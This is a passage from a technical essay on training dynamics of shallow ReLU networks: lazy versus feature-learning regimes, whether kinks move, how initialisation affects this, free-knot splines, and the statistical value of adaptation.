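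In the mean-field row, the estimate is inconsistent with the assumption that the kernel stays constant, so it shows only that we should not expect lazy training there. The higher learning rates used with this scaling bring the training time back to order 1. We can think of the units as particles sampled from a distribution, with the output as their average. Each particle moves in a velocity field that depends on the others only through the residuals. Adding units enlarges the sample without changing how a typical unit behaves. Williams and colleagues note that a network of finite width differs from the infinite one by random fluctuations of order 1/√m.

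The durations in the table hold for errors that the network can remove quickly. An error component whose eigenvalue is small relative to the whole kernel lasts longer, and kinks move proportionally further. In the earlier example with 30 training points, λ₀ was at most 0.0093, so with the output divided by √m, the slowest component lasts over a hundred times as long as the table shows and could move a kink by about 1 instead of 0.01 at a width of 10,000. This larger movement mainly affects kinks between two close neighbours whose residuals have opposite signs, because elsewhere those two residuals nearly cancel in the sum that drives the kink. The criterion doesn't account for such errors because it uses D‖r‖ as the gradient's length, which is correct only for the components that the network removes fastest.

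Holzmüller and Steinwart prove the m^(−3/2) law for standard weights with zero biases, up to an arbitrarily small addition to the exponent. As long as no kink reaches a training point, only four numbers matter: the slopes and intercepts of the network's two straight lines on either side of 0. Two eigenvalues are of order m and belong mainly to the slopes, which all m output weights can change together. The other two are of order 1 and belong mainly to the intercepts, which depend on the hidden biases and a single output bias. The theorem requires the best-fitting lines to pass close to the origin, so that almost none of the error is associated with the two smaller eigenvalues. If the intercepts have to change by a fixed amount, the errors last for a time of order 1, and the same estimate gives a kink movement of order m^(−1/2).

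### A phase diagram for wide ReLU networks

Multiplying the output and making one layer's weights larger than the other's are different changes, so Luo and colleagues map them on two axes, much as a phase diagram of water uses temperature and pressure. For a network of width m, they write the typical starting contribution of a unit, avw, as m^(−γ), and the ratio of output to input weights, v/w, as m^(−γ′). A larger γ means a smaller starting function, and a larger γ′ means smaller output weights relative to the input weights. The map describes the limit of infinite width because its boundaries are sharp only in that limit.

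The boundaries follow from how much the weights have to grow. At their starting size, the m units can together produce an output of about m^(1−γ). When γ is below 1, this is far more than the targets require, so tiny relative changes in the weights are enough and training is lazy. When γ is above 1, the weights have to grow before the network can fit the targets. The kinks stay in place if only the output weights grow, which happens if they are still much smaller than the input weights once the network fits. This condition is equivalent to γ′ > γ − 1.

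The three regions are therefore:

- **lazy**, which Luo and colleagues call linear: γ < 1, or γ′ > γ − 1
- **condensed**: γ > 1 and γ′ < γ − 1
- **critical**: the line between them, which is γ = 1 for γ′ up to 0 and γ′ = γ − 1 after that

If m = 10,000, a = 1 and each unit starts with a slope change of 10⁻⁶, then γ is 1.5. Starting from w = 1 and v = 10⁻⁶, v has to grow a hundredfold, to about 10⁻⁴. This is still negligible beside w, so the conserved quantity v² − w² − b² keeps w and b almost unchanged. If instead w = v = 0.001, with the biases rescaled to keep the function the same, both weights have to grow about tenfold, and the kinks can gather as they do. The first network is in the lazy region even though its output weights grow a hundredfold, because the function is linear in those weights and their growth doesn't make the linearisation less accurate.

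Luo and colleagues prove that the relative movement of the input weights, including biases, goes to zero in the lazy region and to infinity in the condensed one. The result for the condensed region assumes that the network ends up fitting the data closely, which Boursier and Flammarion's three-point example shows is not guaranteed from small initial weights. Relative movement also includes growth, so a unit whose w and b both increase tenfold has moved far by this measure even though its kink has not moved. The evidence that units gather in the condensed region is experimental.

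They trained 1,000 units on four points on a line, with the two layers at equal scale. At γ = 0.5 the units finished nearly where they started, and at γ = 1.75 the units that still mattered pointed in a few directions. They then compared widths of 1,000, 10,000 and 1,000,000. In the condensed region the clusters became tighter as the network widened, and on the critical line they stayed about equally tight. So adding units can make a network less lazy, provided the starting weights shrink fast enough as units are added. For widths from 1,000 to 40,000, the boundary between relative movement that shrinks with width and relative movement that grows with it fell close to the predicted line. A similar map for MNIST agreed with the prediction.

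Common initialisations fall in different regimes. Dividing the output by √m gives γ = ½ and γ′ = 0, and He's recipe gives γ = γ′ = ½, so both are lazy. Mean-field scaling, with γ = 1 and γ′ = 0, is on the critical line. The 2010 recipe of Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio is also on this line. For a network with one input, it gives the weights in both layers a variance of 2/(m + 1). This seemingly small change from He's recipe makes the input weights √m times smaller and raises the total movement of a kink from order m^(−3/2) to order 1.

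### The balance between the layers

The horizontal and vertical axes of such a map matter for different reasons, which are easiest to see in one unit. With **w** = (w, b) as before, let **p** = v**w**, whose direction fixes the kink and whose length p measures the unit's effect on the function. Gradient flow changes **p** along its own direction with strength v² + w² + b², which makes the unit larger or smaller, and sideways with strength only v², which moves its kink. So the output weight v determines how much of the response goes into moving the kink.

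Kunin and colleagues call a unit upstream if δ = v² − w² − b² is positive, because the earlier layer then learns faster, and downstream if δ is negative. With equal learning rates, a unit's direction turns at a rate proportional to

v²/p = (√(δ² + 4p²) + δ) / 2p

The effect of shrinking p depends on δ. For a balanced unit, with δ = 0, the rate stays at 1. For an upstream unit, it is about δ/p, which grows without limit. For a downstream unit, it is about p/|δ|, which goes to zero. Small weights therefore promote gathering only if the layers are not too unbalanced in the downstream direction.

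Kunin and colleagues tested this on wide ReLU networks that learned from a narrow one. At a large overall scale, training was lazy. At a small scale, the units of upstream networks aligned closely with the narrow network's directions, while those of downstream networks did not. Upstream networks also changed many activation patterns even though their weights moved only a short distance overall. Measuring laziness by how far the weights move would therefore misclassify these networks as lazy.

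The ReLU is essential to this. In a network with one linear unit, a strongly upstream start is lazy, because the unit can turn quickly without changing the kernel much. When a ReLU unit turns, it becomes active at some training points and inactive at others, so the kernel does change.

An experiment in *Shallow Univariate ReLu Networks as Splines* varies the balance alone, by rescaling every unit by the same factor α without changing the starting function. A large α makes the network downstream. The table gives the mean absolute distance between the trained function and two ways of joining the same data, averaged over five random seeds:

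| α | Even kinks: from straight lines | Even kinks: from cubic spline | He: from straight lines | He: from cubic spline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.251 | 0.326 | 0.202 | 0.293 |
| 1 | 0.137 | 0.199 | 0.134 | 0.211 |
| 3 | 0.030 | 0.117 | 0.132 | 0.209 |
| 10 | 0.122 | 0.034 | 0.115 | 0.088 |
| 100 | 0.159 | 0.030 | 0.161 | 0.056 |

With evenly spread kinks, the network was piecewise linear but underfit at small α, nearly joined the data with straight lines at α = 3, and was close to the natural cubic spline at α = 100. At intermediate α, the kinks collected near the training points. At smaller α, they formed tighter clusters at only some of the points, and whole clusters later shifted or split.

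With standard He initialisation, the clean linear stage disappears: the function stays at least 0.115 away from the straight lines. Even at α = 100, it is nearly twice as far from the cubic spline as it is with evenly spaced kinks. The paper attributes this to kinks crowding around the origin and to a starting function that isn't flat. The networks with evenly spaced kinks started perfectly flat, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. Either way, balance determines whether the kinks can move, but the result also depends on where they start.

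### Keeping feature learning as width grows

If scale decides, some choice of scale should let wide networks keep learning features. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, show how to choose it for networks of any depth. They consider all recipes in which each layer's multiplier, the size of its starting weights and the learning rate are powers of the width. Some recipes diverge as the width grows, and others leave the function unchanged. Yang and Hu prove that every remaining recipe has an infinite-width limit that either learns features or follows gradient descent with a fixed kernel, but not both.

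Networks with standard weights and one learning rate for all layers train in the kernel regime when they are wide. The learning rate has to shrink as 1/m, where m is the width, to keep training stable, and at that rate the hidden layers hardly change. Yang and Hu confirmed this limit on the learning rate by training networks with two hidden layers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images.

Their alternative, the maximal-update parametrisation, lets every layer change as much as it can without causing a blow-up. In a deep network, it multiplies the first layer by √m, divides the last by √m, and starts all trainable weights with variance 1/m. The largest usable learning rate then doesn't depend on the width. For one hidden layer, it is equivalent to mean-field scaling. With ReLU units, the √m and 1/√m cancel, leaving an ordinary network in which the weights of both layers start at size 1/√m.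 Up to a constant, that is Glorot's initialisation again, so the kinks of a shallow network with few inputs and Glorot weights already keep moving.

*Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends the dichotomy to adaptive optimisers, which use each parameter's gradients to adjust its step. For these optimisers, the alternative to feature learning is an "operator regime", a nonlinear version of the kernel regime. Liang and Montúfar similarly found lazy training without a fixed kernel under mirror flow.

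Yang and Hu's either-or is compatible with the spectrum that Kunin and colleagues describe, because it is about limits. A network of width 10,000 has a scale but no exponent. Multiply the output of a mean-field network by 100 at every width, and its limit still learns features, yet by the estimate above its kinks move only about a hundredth as far. To predict what a particular network will do, one needs the constants as well as the powers of m. (Yang and Hu's assumptions also exclude the ReLU strictly speaking, because its slope jumps.)

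### Step size, training time and unequal units

The criterion doesn't depend on the step size η, which is fine for gradient flow but not for training with large steps. If the step size is larger than 2 divided by the kernel's largest eigenvalue, the error grows by a constant factor with each step. After a number of steps proportional to log m, the error can be large enough to change the hidden weights substantially, even if the network looked lazy at the start. Yang and Hu mention a toy model that leaves the kernel regime in about that time. This is consistent with their theorem, which covers only a number of steps that stays fixed as the width grows. Large steps also break the conservation of δ, so a network may not keep its initial balance.

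Training time raises a similar problem. For the squared loss, Chizat and colleagues' bound on the difference from the linearised model grows as the square of the training time. Luo and colleagues cover unlimited time, but only when the network is "sufficiently" wide and the smallest eigenvalue is positive. If a downstream network can't fit the data with its original kinks, it first fits what it can, then starts to turn its units after a delay that grows with |δ|. Kunin and colleagues call this a delayed rich regime. "Lazy" therefore describes a network over some period of training, and we can't tell from the starting scale how long that period will be.

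The scaling arguments also treat all units as alike. If w, b and v are independent standard Gaussians, about 29% of the units are upstream and the rest downstream, whether the output is divided by √m or by m. Kunin and colleagues make the same point about the two scalings and leave the role of the spread among units to future work. The difference between the two scalings must therefore come from overall scale rather than balance.

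With He's recipe and zero biases, the ratio v/w has a Cauchy distribution, so its spread is extreme. At a width of 10,000, its typical size is 0.01, but the largest of the 10,000 ratios is usually around 64. If a kink moves by about |v/w|/m in total, it reaches a training point at distance 1 only if |v/w| exceeds m. Adding up this probability over all units gives a chance of about 0.6/√m that at least one kink reaches the point. Holzmüller and Steinwart simulated 10,000 runs at each of several widths and found roughly this kind of decline, including with stochastic gradient descent.

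The decline depended on the choice of data. Adding a constant Δ to every target forced the intercepts to change, and the pattern broke down once the width was well above 1/Δ. In that regime, the same estimate predicts that the number of kinks reaching the data grows like √m, even though a typical kink moves less as the width m increases. The units whose kinks reach the data have tiny input weights, so at first they hardly bend the function.

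## When frozen kinks prevent a good fit

A wide network can fit curved data without moving its kinks only if enough kinks start among the training points. If the biases start at zero, all the kinks start at 0, so gradient descent has to move some of them out to the data to learn a curved target. Holzmüller and Steinwart prove that for a large class of data sets, gradient descent almost never moves them there.

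Their opening example has 300 training points, none with an input between −0.5 and 0.5. The target bends several times on each side, at distances between 1.5 and 4 from the origin, and a network with 16 units could follow it closely. But when such a network starts from He initialisation with zero biases, no kink gets further than 0.2 from the origin. The network converges to the best straight line for the points on the left and another for the points on the right.

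### The conditions of the theorem

The theorem covers networks with an output bias and makes three main assumptions:

- No training input is too close to 0, and each side of 0 has at least two different inputs.
- The best straight line on each side passes through the origin, or misses it by less than about 1/√m, where m is the width.
- The step size is at most a constant divided by m.

The probability that no kink ever reaches a training point during training then tends to 1 as the width m grows. If the lines pass exactly through the origin, the probability that a kink does reach one falls roughly as m^(−1/2). Each output weight and the output bias change by at most about 1/m, and the input weights and hidden biases by at most about m^(−3/2).

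The kink most sensitive to its unit's bias belongs to the unit with the smallest input weight. Among m random input weights, the smallest is usually about 1/m in magnitude, so even this kink moves by only about 1/√m.

The step-size condition is mild. In the experiments below, the limit was about 0.4/m, half the step size at which training becomes unstable. The theorem also holds for leaky ReLUs, which keep a small slope where an ordinary ReLU is off, so units that switch off permanently are not the cause of the poor fit.

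### Six points

The smallest example has six training points: (−3, −1), (−2, 2), (−1, −1), (1, 1), (2, −2) and (3, 1). A small network can fit them exactly, for instance with five units that are active to the right of −3, −2, −1, 1 and 2, slope changes of 3, −6, 4, −4 and 6 respectively, and an output bias of −1.

On the right, the targets add up to 0, and so do the targets multiplied by their inputs (1 − 4 + 3), so the best straight line is f = 0. The same is true on the left. Holzmüller and Steinwart measure the risk as half the mean squared error, so the lowest risk for any network that is straight on each side is 12/12 = 1.

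To see why gradient descent ends up there, write the function on the right as px + q. The slope p is the sum of wv over the right-facing units, and the intercept q is the sum of vb over the same units plus the output bias. While the hidden biases are still close to zero, gradient flow on the summed squared loss gives

dp/dt = −(Σw² + Σv²) Σ r x

dq/dt = −(Σv²) Σ r − (the sum of r over all six points)

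The weight sums are over the right-facing units, and the other residual sums are over the three points on the right. With He initialisation, Σw² is about m and Σv² is about 1, so each side has one of the fast directions and one of the slow directions described earlier.

At the start f = px, so Σ r x = 14p and Σ r = 6p. The slope disappears in a time of about 1/(14m). During that time a kink moves at speed 6p(v/w), so it travels about 0.4p(v/w)/m, where p is the starting slope. At a width of 1,000, that is about 0.00002 for a typical unit. Even this movement is temporary. The same gradient also shifts the intercept slightly away from 0, and while the slow directions correct this shift, Σ r has the opposite sign and the kinks drift back.

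Once both lines are flat, Σ r and Σ r x are zero on each side, so all three velocities of a unit with its kink near 0 are zero, even though the residuals are as large as 2.

A unit whose kink had passed x = 1 would behave differently, because its sums would leave out some of the points. If the unit bends the function downward, its kink moves back to x = 1. If it bends the function upward, its kink moves on to x = 2, where the target is lowest, and gets trapped there while the unit's weights grow. One such unit could be enough for the network to start fitting the data, but in a wide network it is unlikely that any kink gets that far.

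Here the kinks never reach the data, whereas in Boursier and Flammarion's three-point example, small starting weights let the useful kinks move past it. Extra units make the problem worse because they make the slopes change faster. For a fixed data set like this one, the result holds at any width, including widths far above the number of training points. Holzmüller and Steinwart also show that adding three suitable points puts any one-dimensional data set without an input at 0 into this class, so someone could sabotage training with very little data.

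### What "inconsistent" means

A learning method is consistent for a data distribution if its error on new data approaches the lowest possible error as the number of training points n grows. It is universally consistent if it is consistent for every distribution, usually under some condition such as bounded values. Suitable versions of nearest-neighbour and kernel regression are universally consistent, and statisticians regard this as a minimum requirement.

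Holzmüller and Steinwart let the width grow with n, but slightly more slowly than n. The networks can then approximate any reasonable target ever more closely, so a lack of units cannot explain a persistent error. They prove that the error still stays above the optimum for every distribution whose inputs are bounded away from 0, whose best-fitting lines pass through the origin, and whose target is not itself made of two straight lines. A weaker version of the result allows a few inputs near 0.

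The width m has to stay below the sample size n because of sampling error. Even if the best lines for the whole distribution pass through the origin, those for a random sample miss it by about 1/√n. The theorem requires this miss to be less than about 1/√m, so m must be smaller than n. The inconsistency result therefore applies to under-parametrised networks, unlike the result for a fixed data set.

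The method is not universally consistent for multidimensional inputs either, because if all the inputs lie on a line through the origin, the network behaves along that line exactly like a network with one-dimensional inputs.

I think the word "inconsistent" makes the finding sound broader than it is. One distribution is enough to refute universal consistency, and real data will rarely have two best lines that both pass through the origin. How much the finding matters depends on what happens when the lines don't both pass through it.

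### How often kinks reached the data

In the simulations mentioned earlier, Holzmüller and Steinwart drew m² training points at random from the six above and checked whether any kink left the interval from −1 to 1. The share of networks in which one did fell roughly as m^(−1/2), and this decline was already visible in small networks. The share that escaped the bad solution may be lower still, since a kink that bends the function the wrong way goes back.

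For the runs with stochastic gradient descent, they used batches of 16 points and stopped training once the error on separate validation data stopped improving. They note that without this early stopping, the noise might still move kinks to the data after a very large number of steps.

Early stopping also made crossings rarer under ordinary gradient descent, especially with a small step size. With m² random points, sampling error makes the best lines miss the origin by about 1/m, and gradient descent corrects this late in training, along the slow directions. The kinks keep moving in the meantime, so they move less if training stops early.

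Raising all targets by a constant Δ moves the best lines away from the origin. By the earlier estimate, the expected number of kinks that reach the data is of order Δ√m in wide networks. Crossings should therefore become likely at widths of at least 1/Δ², which is 10,000 for Δ = 0.01. So for most data sets the trap is probably a problem only at moderate widths, though these can still be thousands of units.

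Another test used a two-dimensional data set that does not lie on a line. Its 33 points lie on 11 rays from the origin, with three points per ray at distances 0.9, 1 and 1.1 and targets 1, −2 and 1. With zero biases, every kink is a line through the origin and cannot separate points on the same ray, so the network's function is straight along each ray. The best such function predicts 0.

For widths from 128 to 8,192, they trained 1,000 networks each for a million passes through the data. The chance that a kink reached a data point was higher than with one input, but it again fell as width increased. Even after a kink crossed a data point, the error often did not fall even a millionth below that of the best function that is straight along each ray.

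### Starting the kinks among the data

The theorem grew out of an earlier observation. In *A Sober Look at Neural Network Initializations*, Steinwart (2019) trained networks of 16, 128 and 1,024 units on inputs between 0 and 1. With zero biases, all kinks start at the left edge of the data. Half of the units are active only to the left of their kinks, so they output zero at every training point and never change.

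When the target was the sine wave sin(2πx), some kinks moved, but none got past x = 1/4, where the wave peaks. The networks fitted the rising part on the left well and the rest very poorly. They also failed to learn a tent-shaped function with its peak at 1/3. Training lasted only 250 passes through the data, so this experiment alone doesn't show whether the networks were stuck or just learning slowly.

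Small positive biases, another common choice, don't solve the problem. With b = 0.1 and He's weights, about half of the kinks land to the left of the data, and most of the others are close to 0. Steinwart therefore proposed first drawing the kink's position β uniformly from the range of the data, then drawing w as before and setting b = −wβ. With this initialization, the networks with 128 and 1,024 units learned both targets within the same 250 passes. The network with 16 units did less well, as expected if random placement leaves gaps that the kinks don't move to fill.

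*Shallow Univariate ReLu Networks as Splines* contains a more controlled comparison. Sahs and colleagues had noticed that when a network learns a sine, its kinks "cannot migrate very far" from their starting positions, even if it has plenty of kinks. To check that the starting positions mattered, they trained networks of 21 units on the interval from −2 to 2, once from a standard initialisation and once with the kinks spread evenly over the data. They chose the remaining weights so that both networks started from nearly the same function. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of the test loss over five runs, after 10,000 passes.

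| Target | Standard start | Evenly spread kinks |
|---|---|---|
| Sine | 4.10 ± 2.25 | 2.28 ± 0.46 |
| Quadratic, x²/2 | 0.103 ± 0.040 | 0.112 ± 0.025 |

Spreading out the kinks nearly halved the loss for the sine but made no clear difference for the quadratic. Sahs and colleagues attribute this to the sine curving strongly far from the origin, where standard initialization puts few kinks. That can't be the whole explanation, because the quadratic, x²/2, has the same second derivative far from the origin as near it.

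The result for the sine is also less certain than it looks from the means, because with five runs and such a wide spread, the difference in means is under two standard errors. The clearest effect may be on reliability, since the standard deviation fell by a factor of five.

### More kinks or faster ones

The simplest reply to Holzmüller and Steinwart is to use random biases and many units. The convergence theorem of Du and colleagues then guarantees a perfect fit, because there are already enough kinks between the training points. Holzmüller and Steinwart accept this but point out that the guarantee covers only the training error, and that nobody had settled the intermediate case of random biases in a network that isn't very wide.

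*Shallow Univariate ReLu Networks as Splines* estimates that if the kinks and the data are both spread evenly, the width has to grow as the square of the number of training points for every point to be likely to have a straight piece to itself. This is the birthday problem, with training points in place of people and pieces in place of days. With 30 points, the chance that no two share a piece is about 60% for 900 kinks and about 95% for 9,000.

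That is a lot of units for a simple curve. The same paper compares gradient descent with dynamic programming, which finds the best places for the kinks. For a quadratic target, dynamic programming brought the training error close to zero with around 100 pieces. All the variants of gradient descent needed far more, though Adam, a widely used adaptive optimiser, did better than the others. Relying on width works, but it takes extra units to make up for the immobile kinks.

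Changing the learning rates is another way to avoid this failure. It depends on the slopes learning about m times faster than the intercepts, and Holzmüller and Steinwart suggest making the first layer learn faster. Dividing the output by √m has a similar effect, because it amounts to a lower learning rate for the output weights. Slopes and intercepts then learn at comparable speeds. A typical kink still moves by only about 1/√m, but the ratios v/w vary so much between units that around √m of the m kinks should reach the data, even if all of them start at 0. The theorem then no longer applies, but the network may still fit poorly.

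### Optimising the positions directly

One could also choose the kink positions deliberately. In numerical analysis, a free-knot linear spline is a function made of straight pieces with adjustable kinks, and a shallow ReLU network with one input can represent exactly the same functions. Appella, Arridge and colleagues (2024), in *Equidistribution-based training of Free Knot Splines and ReLU Neural Networks*, use this equivalence to find out what goes wrong in ordinary training.

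They first trained networks of 16 units with Adam for 50,000 steps on known functions between 0 and 1. One set of networks had PyTorch's default start, and the other had all its kinks inside the interval. These are the final squared errors:

| Target | Default start | Kinks start inside the interval |
|---|---|---|
| sin(πx) | 3.9 × 10⁻³ | 4.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| x^(2/3) | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| A short burst of oscillation around 0.75 | 8.5 × 10⁻³ | 8.2 × 10⁻³ |

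Better starting positions reduced the error for the sine by a factor of about 800 but hardly helped with the burst, because most evenly spread kinks are in the wrong place for it. The kinks in these networks moved during training, crossing, merging and sometimes leaving the interval, but they did not gather where the burst oscillates or near 0, where x^(2/3) bends most sharply. Movable kinks are evidently not enough for a good fit if gradient descent doesn't move them to useful places.

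If a straight piece of length h joins two points of a smooth function u, its integrated squared error is about h⁵(u″)²/120. For a given number of pieces, the total error is smallest when every piece contributes the same amount, so the best knot positions make h|u″|^(2/5) equal across pieces. For x^(2/3) with 16 knots, including the two ends, the first piece should be about 0.003 long and the last about 0.14. With this spacing, the squared error falls as 1/N⁴ in the number of knots N, compared with only 1/N^(7/3) for even spacing.

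Appella and colleagues therefore train in two stages. The first moves the kinks until h|u″|^(2/5) is nearly equal across the pieces, and the second fits the weights. The first stage worked well and moved the kinks smoothly into place, but the second was still very slow in a ReLU network.

Neighbouring ReLUs are almost the same function, so a small local correction takes large slope changes that nearly cancel. The condition number, the ratio of the fitting problem's largest eigenvalue to its smallest, measures this difficulty. When it is large, some errors decay far more slowly than others. For ReLUs it grows as N⁴, where N is the number of kinks. In one example with 64 kinks it was 63 million, and describing the same function by its heights at the kinks instead of its slope changes reduced it to 3.7. Switching to the heights for the second stage removed the problem, and the best splines with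 64 kinks reached squared errors of around 10⁻¹⁰.

This complicates the case against frozen kinks, because a poor fit after a long training run could come from kinks in the wrong places or from slope changes that haven't finished adjusting. Holzmüller and Steinwart's theorem rules out the second explanation for their data, but the experiments with sines don't rule it out.

Other recent work faces the same two difficulties. *Controlled Learning of Pointwise Nonlinearities in Neural-Network-Like Architectures* (2024) notes that adjusting knots and weights together is a highly non-convex problem, so a search can end in a poor solution, and that ReLUs are badly conditioned. It, too, describes the function by its heights. *Best free knot linear spline approximation and its application to neural networks* (2024) treats only one free kink and turns the search into a mixed-integer linear programme,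 an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers.

*Leveraging KANs for Expedient Training of Multichannel MLPs* (2025) makes the knot positions trainable in Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, whose connections each apply a learned function of one variable. It also shows that extra kinks can make the fit much worse without good conditioning. On a non-smooth target, a ReLU-based version of the network had an error of about 0.011 with a coarse grid of knots and 1.35 with a fine one. Starting with a coarse grid and refining it in stages kept the error at about 0.011.

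The two-stage method has a more basic limitation as a fix for ordinary training, because it needs the target's second derivative. You can compute that from a known formula, but with 30 noisy measurements you would have to estimate where the function bends before placing the kinks, which is a large part of what the network was supposed to learn.

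## Whether moving kinks improves prediction

A network with enough kinks among its training points can fit those points without moving any kinks, so the remaining reason to move them is that this might improve predictions on new data. With one input, the improvement is usually small, and other methods can achieve it without moving kinks. The improvement can be very large when there are many inputs and the target depends on only a few directions in the input space. Kinks can also move to places where they make predictions worse.

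### Squared and absolute curvature

When the kinks are frozen and gradient flow trains the output weights, the network finds the fit with the smallest squared curvature, weighted by where the kinks are. Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, found the matching rule for networks whose kinks can be anywhere. They took a function f and asked how small the weights of a network that computes it can be, allowing any width and measuring size by half the sum of all w² and v². Biases are free. The smallest possible value is

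**max( ∫|f″(x)| dx, |f′(−∞) + f′(∞)| )**

where f′(−∞) and f′(∞) are the slopes at the far left and far right.

The integral comes from adding up the contributions of single units. A unit with slope change μ = wv contributes ½(w² + v²), which is smallest when w and v are equal in size, and then equals |μ|. The other term accounts for straight lines. For example, a network can build f(x) = x as (x)₊ − (−x)₊, whose two units contribute 2 in total.

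Suppose the slope has to change by 1 and all input weights are 1. With frozen kinks and a penalty on the square of each unit's slope change, the penalty is 1 if one unit makes the whole change but only 10 × 0.1² = 0.1 if ten units share it equally, so the network spreads the bend out. With a penalty on the absolute value, the total for ten units is 10 × 0.1 = 1, the same as for one unit, so a sharp corner has no higher penalty than a gentle curve.

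A tent function is 0 up to x = −1, rises linearly to 1 at x = 0, falls linearly back to 0 at x = 1 and stays there. Three ReLU units represent it exactly. Its slope changes are 1, −2 and 1, so its total absolute curvature is 4, but its total squared curvature is infinite. If we round off each corner over a stretch of length h, the second derivative there is the slope change divided by h, and the total squared curvature is (1 + 4 + 1)/h. This is 60 for h = 0.1 and 600 for h = 0.01, and it grows without limit as h approaches 0, while the absolute curvature stays at 4.

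Lazy training can still produce corners if both layers learn. In the penalty that Williams and colleagues derive for this case, part of the function can be measured by its squared slope instead. The tent's squared slope integrates to 2, so the full linearisation can produce a tent with a finite penalty.

A small absolute curvature doesn't force kinks to gather either. Savarese and colleagues prove that joining the training points with straight lines, suitably extended at the ends, always achieves the lowest penalty of any perfect fit, but other functions can match it. If the straight-line fit bends upward at two neighbouring points, another fit can bend gradually between them with the same total curvature. When Savarese and colleagues trained networks of 20 and 100 units on the same ten points with a very small weight decay, both reached the lowest possible penalty, 4.35, with different functions.

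### What adaptation is worth with one input

Statisticians measured the value of adapting to the data long before this debate. They call a method linear if its prediction is a weighted sum of the training targets, with weights that depend only on the inputs. Kernel regression and smoothing splines are linear, and so is a network whose kinks are frozen and whose output weights start at zero and train for a fixed time.

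Now consider all functions on an interval whose absolute curvature stays below some limit. We observe n noisy values of one of them and look at the mean squared error for the least favourable function. Donoho and Johnstone (1998), in *Minimax Estimation via Wavelet Shrinkage*, give general formulas for how fast this error can fall. For this class, they yield

- n^(−3/4) for the best linear method
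- n^(−4/5) for the best method of any kind.

*Adaptive piecewise polynomial estimation via trend filtering* (Tibshirani, 2014) gives the same two rates for this class, which is the set of functions whose slope has bounded variation.

A rough calculation for a single corner explains the 3/4. A method that averages over windows of width h is off by about h on a stretch about h long around the corner, which adds about h³ to the squared error. Noise adds about 1/(nh), because each window contains about nh points. The two terms balance at h = n^(−1/4), where both are n^(−3/4). Narrow windows at the corner and wide ones elsewhere would do better, but a linear method fixes its windows without using the targets, so it can't adapt them to the corner's location.

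Ignoring constants, the two rates differ by a factor of only n^(1/20), which is 1.4 for a thousand points and 2 for a million. The difference is larger for some targets. The argument that no method can beat n^(−4/5) uses smooth functions that curve everywhere. For the tent, a method that finds the three kinks has only a handful of numbers left to estimate, so its error should fall about as fast as 1/n. At a thousand points, this beats the linear rate by a factor of nearly 6.

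Parhi and Nowak (2021), in *Near-Minimax Optimal Estimation With Shallow ReLU Neural Networks*, illustrate the problem with a function that oscillates strongly in one part and less in another. A cubic smoothing spline has a single smoothness setting. With a high setting, the spline flattened the oscillations, and with a low one, it fitted the noise in the calmer part. The fit that minimises squared error plus absolute curvature, which is what a ReLU network with weight decay ideally finds, followed both parts well. They adjusted the settings by eye, so the example does not measure the difference in accuracy.

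Williams and colleagues remark that neither kind of penalty has a clear advantage in one dimension. That seems fair when nothing is known about the target. If the target's squared curvature is finite, a smoothing spline also reaches the rate n^(−4/5), so moving the kinks doesn't improve it.

Adaptation doesn't require kinks to move. Trend filtering, which Tibshirani analyses, allows a kink at every interior training point and penalises the sum of the absolute slope changes. This penalty sets many of the slope changes to exactly zero, so the method selects kinks from a fixed set, and it reaches the n^(−4/5) rate. The problem is convex, so the optimisation can't get stuck in a poor solution, and Tibshirani reports that one algorithm handles around a million points. A network with frozen kinks is therefore a linear estimator because gradient descent penalises the squares of its output weights,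 and penalising their absolute values instead would make it adaptive.

With noisy data, stopping training in time matters more than whether the kinks move. When a fit joins noisy points with straight lines, the noise adds two thirds of its variance to the squared error on average, and more data doesn't reduce this. Any network that ends up with such a fit has this error, whether its kinks gathered at the data points or hardly moved.

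### Many inputs and one relevant direction

With several inputs, a kink's hyperplane can turn as well as shift. If **x** is the vector of d inputs and **w** is the vector of a unit's d input weights, the hyperplane is perpendicular to **w**. When the target is g(**u**·**x**), it varies only along the direction **u**, so units with **w** parallel to **u** are enough to fit it, as in the one-dimensional case.

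Frozen units point in random directions. In 100 dimensions, a random direction lies within 60° of **u** with probability about one in twenty million. Almost all the hyperplanes in a network of realistic width are therefore poorly aligned with the target, and the network has to combine many of them to approximate a few well-aligned ones.

We can find how many samples a network with frozen features needs by counting dimensions. On a sphere, any function splits into a constant, a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. The linear parts form a space of d dimensions, the quadratic parts a space of about d²/2 and the cubic parts a space of about d³/6. A network with frozen features that starts from zero and trains on n points can only produce combinations of n functions, which don't depend on **u**. By symmetry, these n functions capture at most a share n/N of a part that belongs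 to a space of N dimensions, averaged over all directions **u**. For a random-feature model of width m, the share is also at most m/N.

With 100 inputs and 10,000 training points, this is what the limit allows:

| Part of the target | Dimensions | Largest share a fixed kernel can capture |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 100 | all |
| Quadratic | 5,049 | all |
| Cubic | 171,600 | 5.8% |
| Quartic | 4,416,225 | 0.2% |

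In 2019, Behrooz Ghorbani and colleagues proved a sharper version for inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions. With clearly fewer than d^(ℓ+1) samples, these kernel methods can fit at most the part of the target that is a polynomial of degree ℓ or lower.

How much this worsens prediction depends on the target. If the target is a single ReLU unit with its hyperplane through the origin and the inputs are Gaussian, the linear part accounts for about 73% of the variance and the quadratic part for 23%. The remaining 3% or so comes from the quartic and higher-order parts. A kernel with somewhat more than d² samples can therefore predict quite well, but learning the last 3% would require on the order of d⁴ samples.

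Gilad Yehudai and Ohad Shamir also proved in 2019 that random features cannot learn even one ReLU unit unless the number of features or the size of their output weights is exponential in d. This result is less severe than it sounds, because the unit's own weights grow polynomially with d, so even a tiny share of its variance is a large error in absolute terms.

### How a gradient step finds the direction

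A network that trains its hidden layer can do better because the first gradient points towards **u**. As in early alignment, the first step adds to each **w** a multiple of v Σ y**x**, summed over the points where the unit is on. For Gaussian inputs, the average of y**x** over all points tends to μ₁**u**, where μ₁ is the average slope of g. Using only the points where a unit is on roughly halves this signal, and sampling noise adds a random vector of length about √(d/n). The direction **u** therefore stands out from the noise once n is several times d. A fixed kernel needs d² samples just for the quadratic part.

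If the average slope is zero, as for cos(**u**·**x**), the full average contains no signal. A ReLU unit still gets some information about **u** because it is active on only half the data, but this signal is weaker by a factor of about √d. Detecting it above the noise takes about d² samples.

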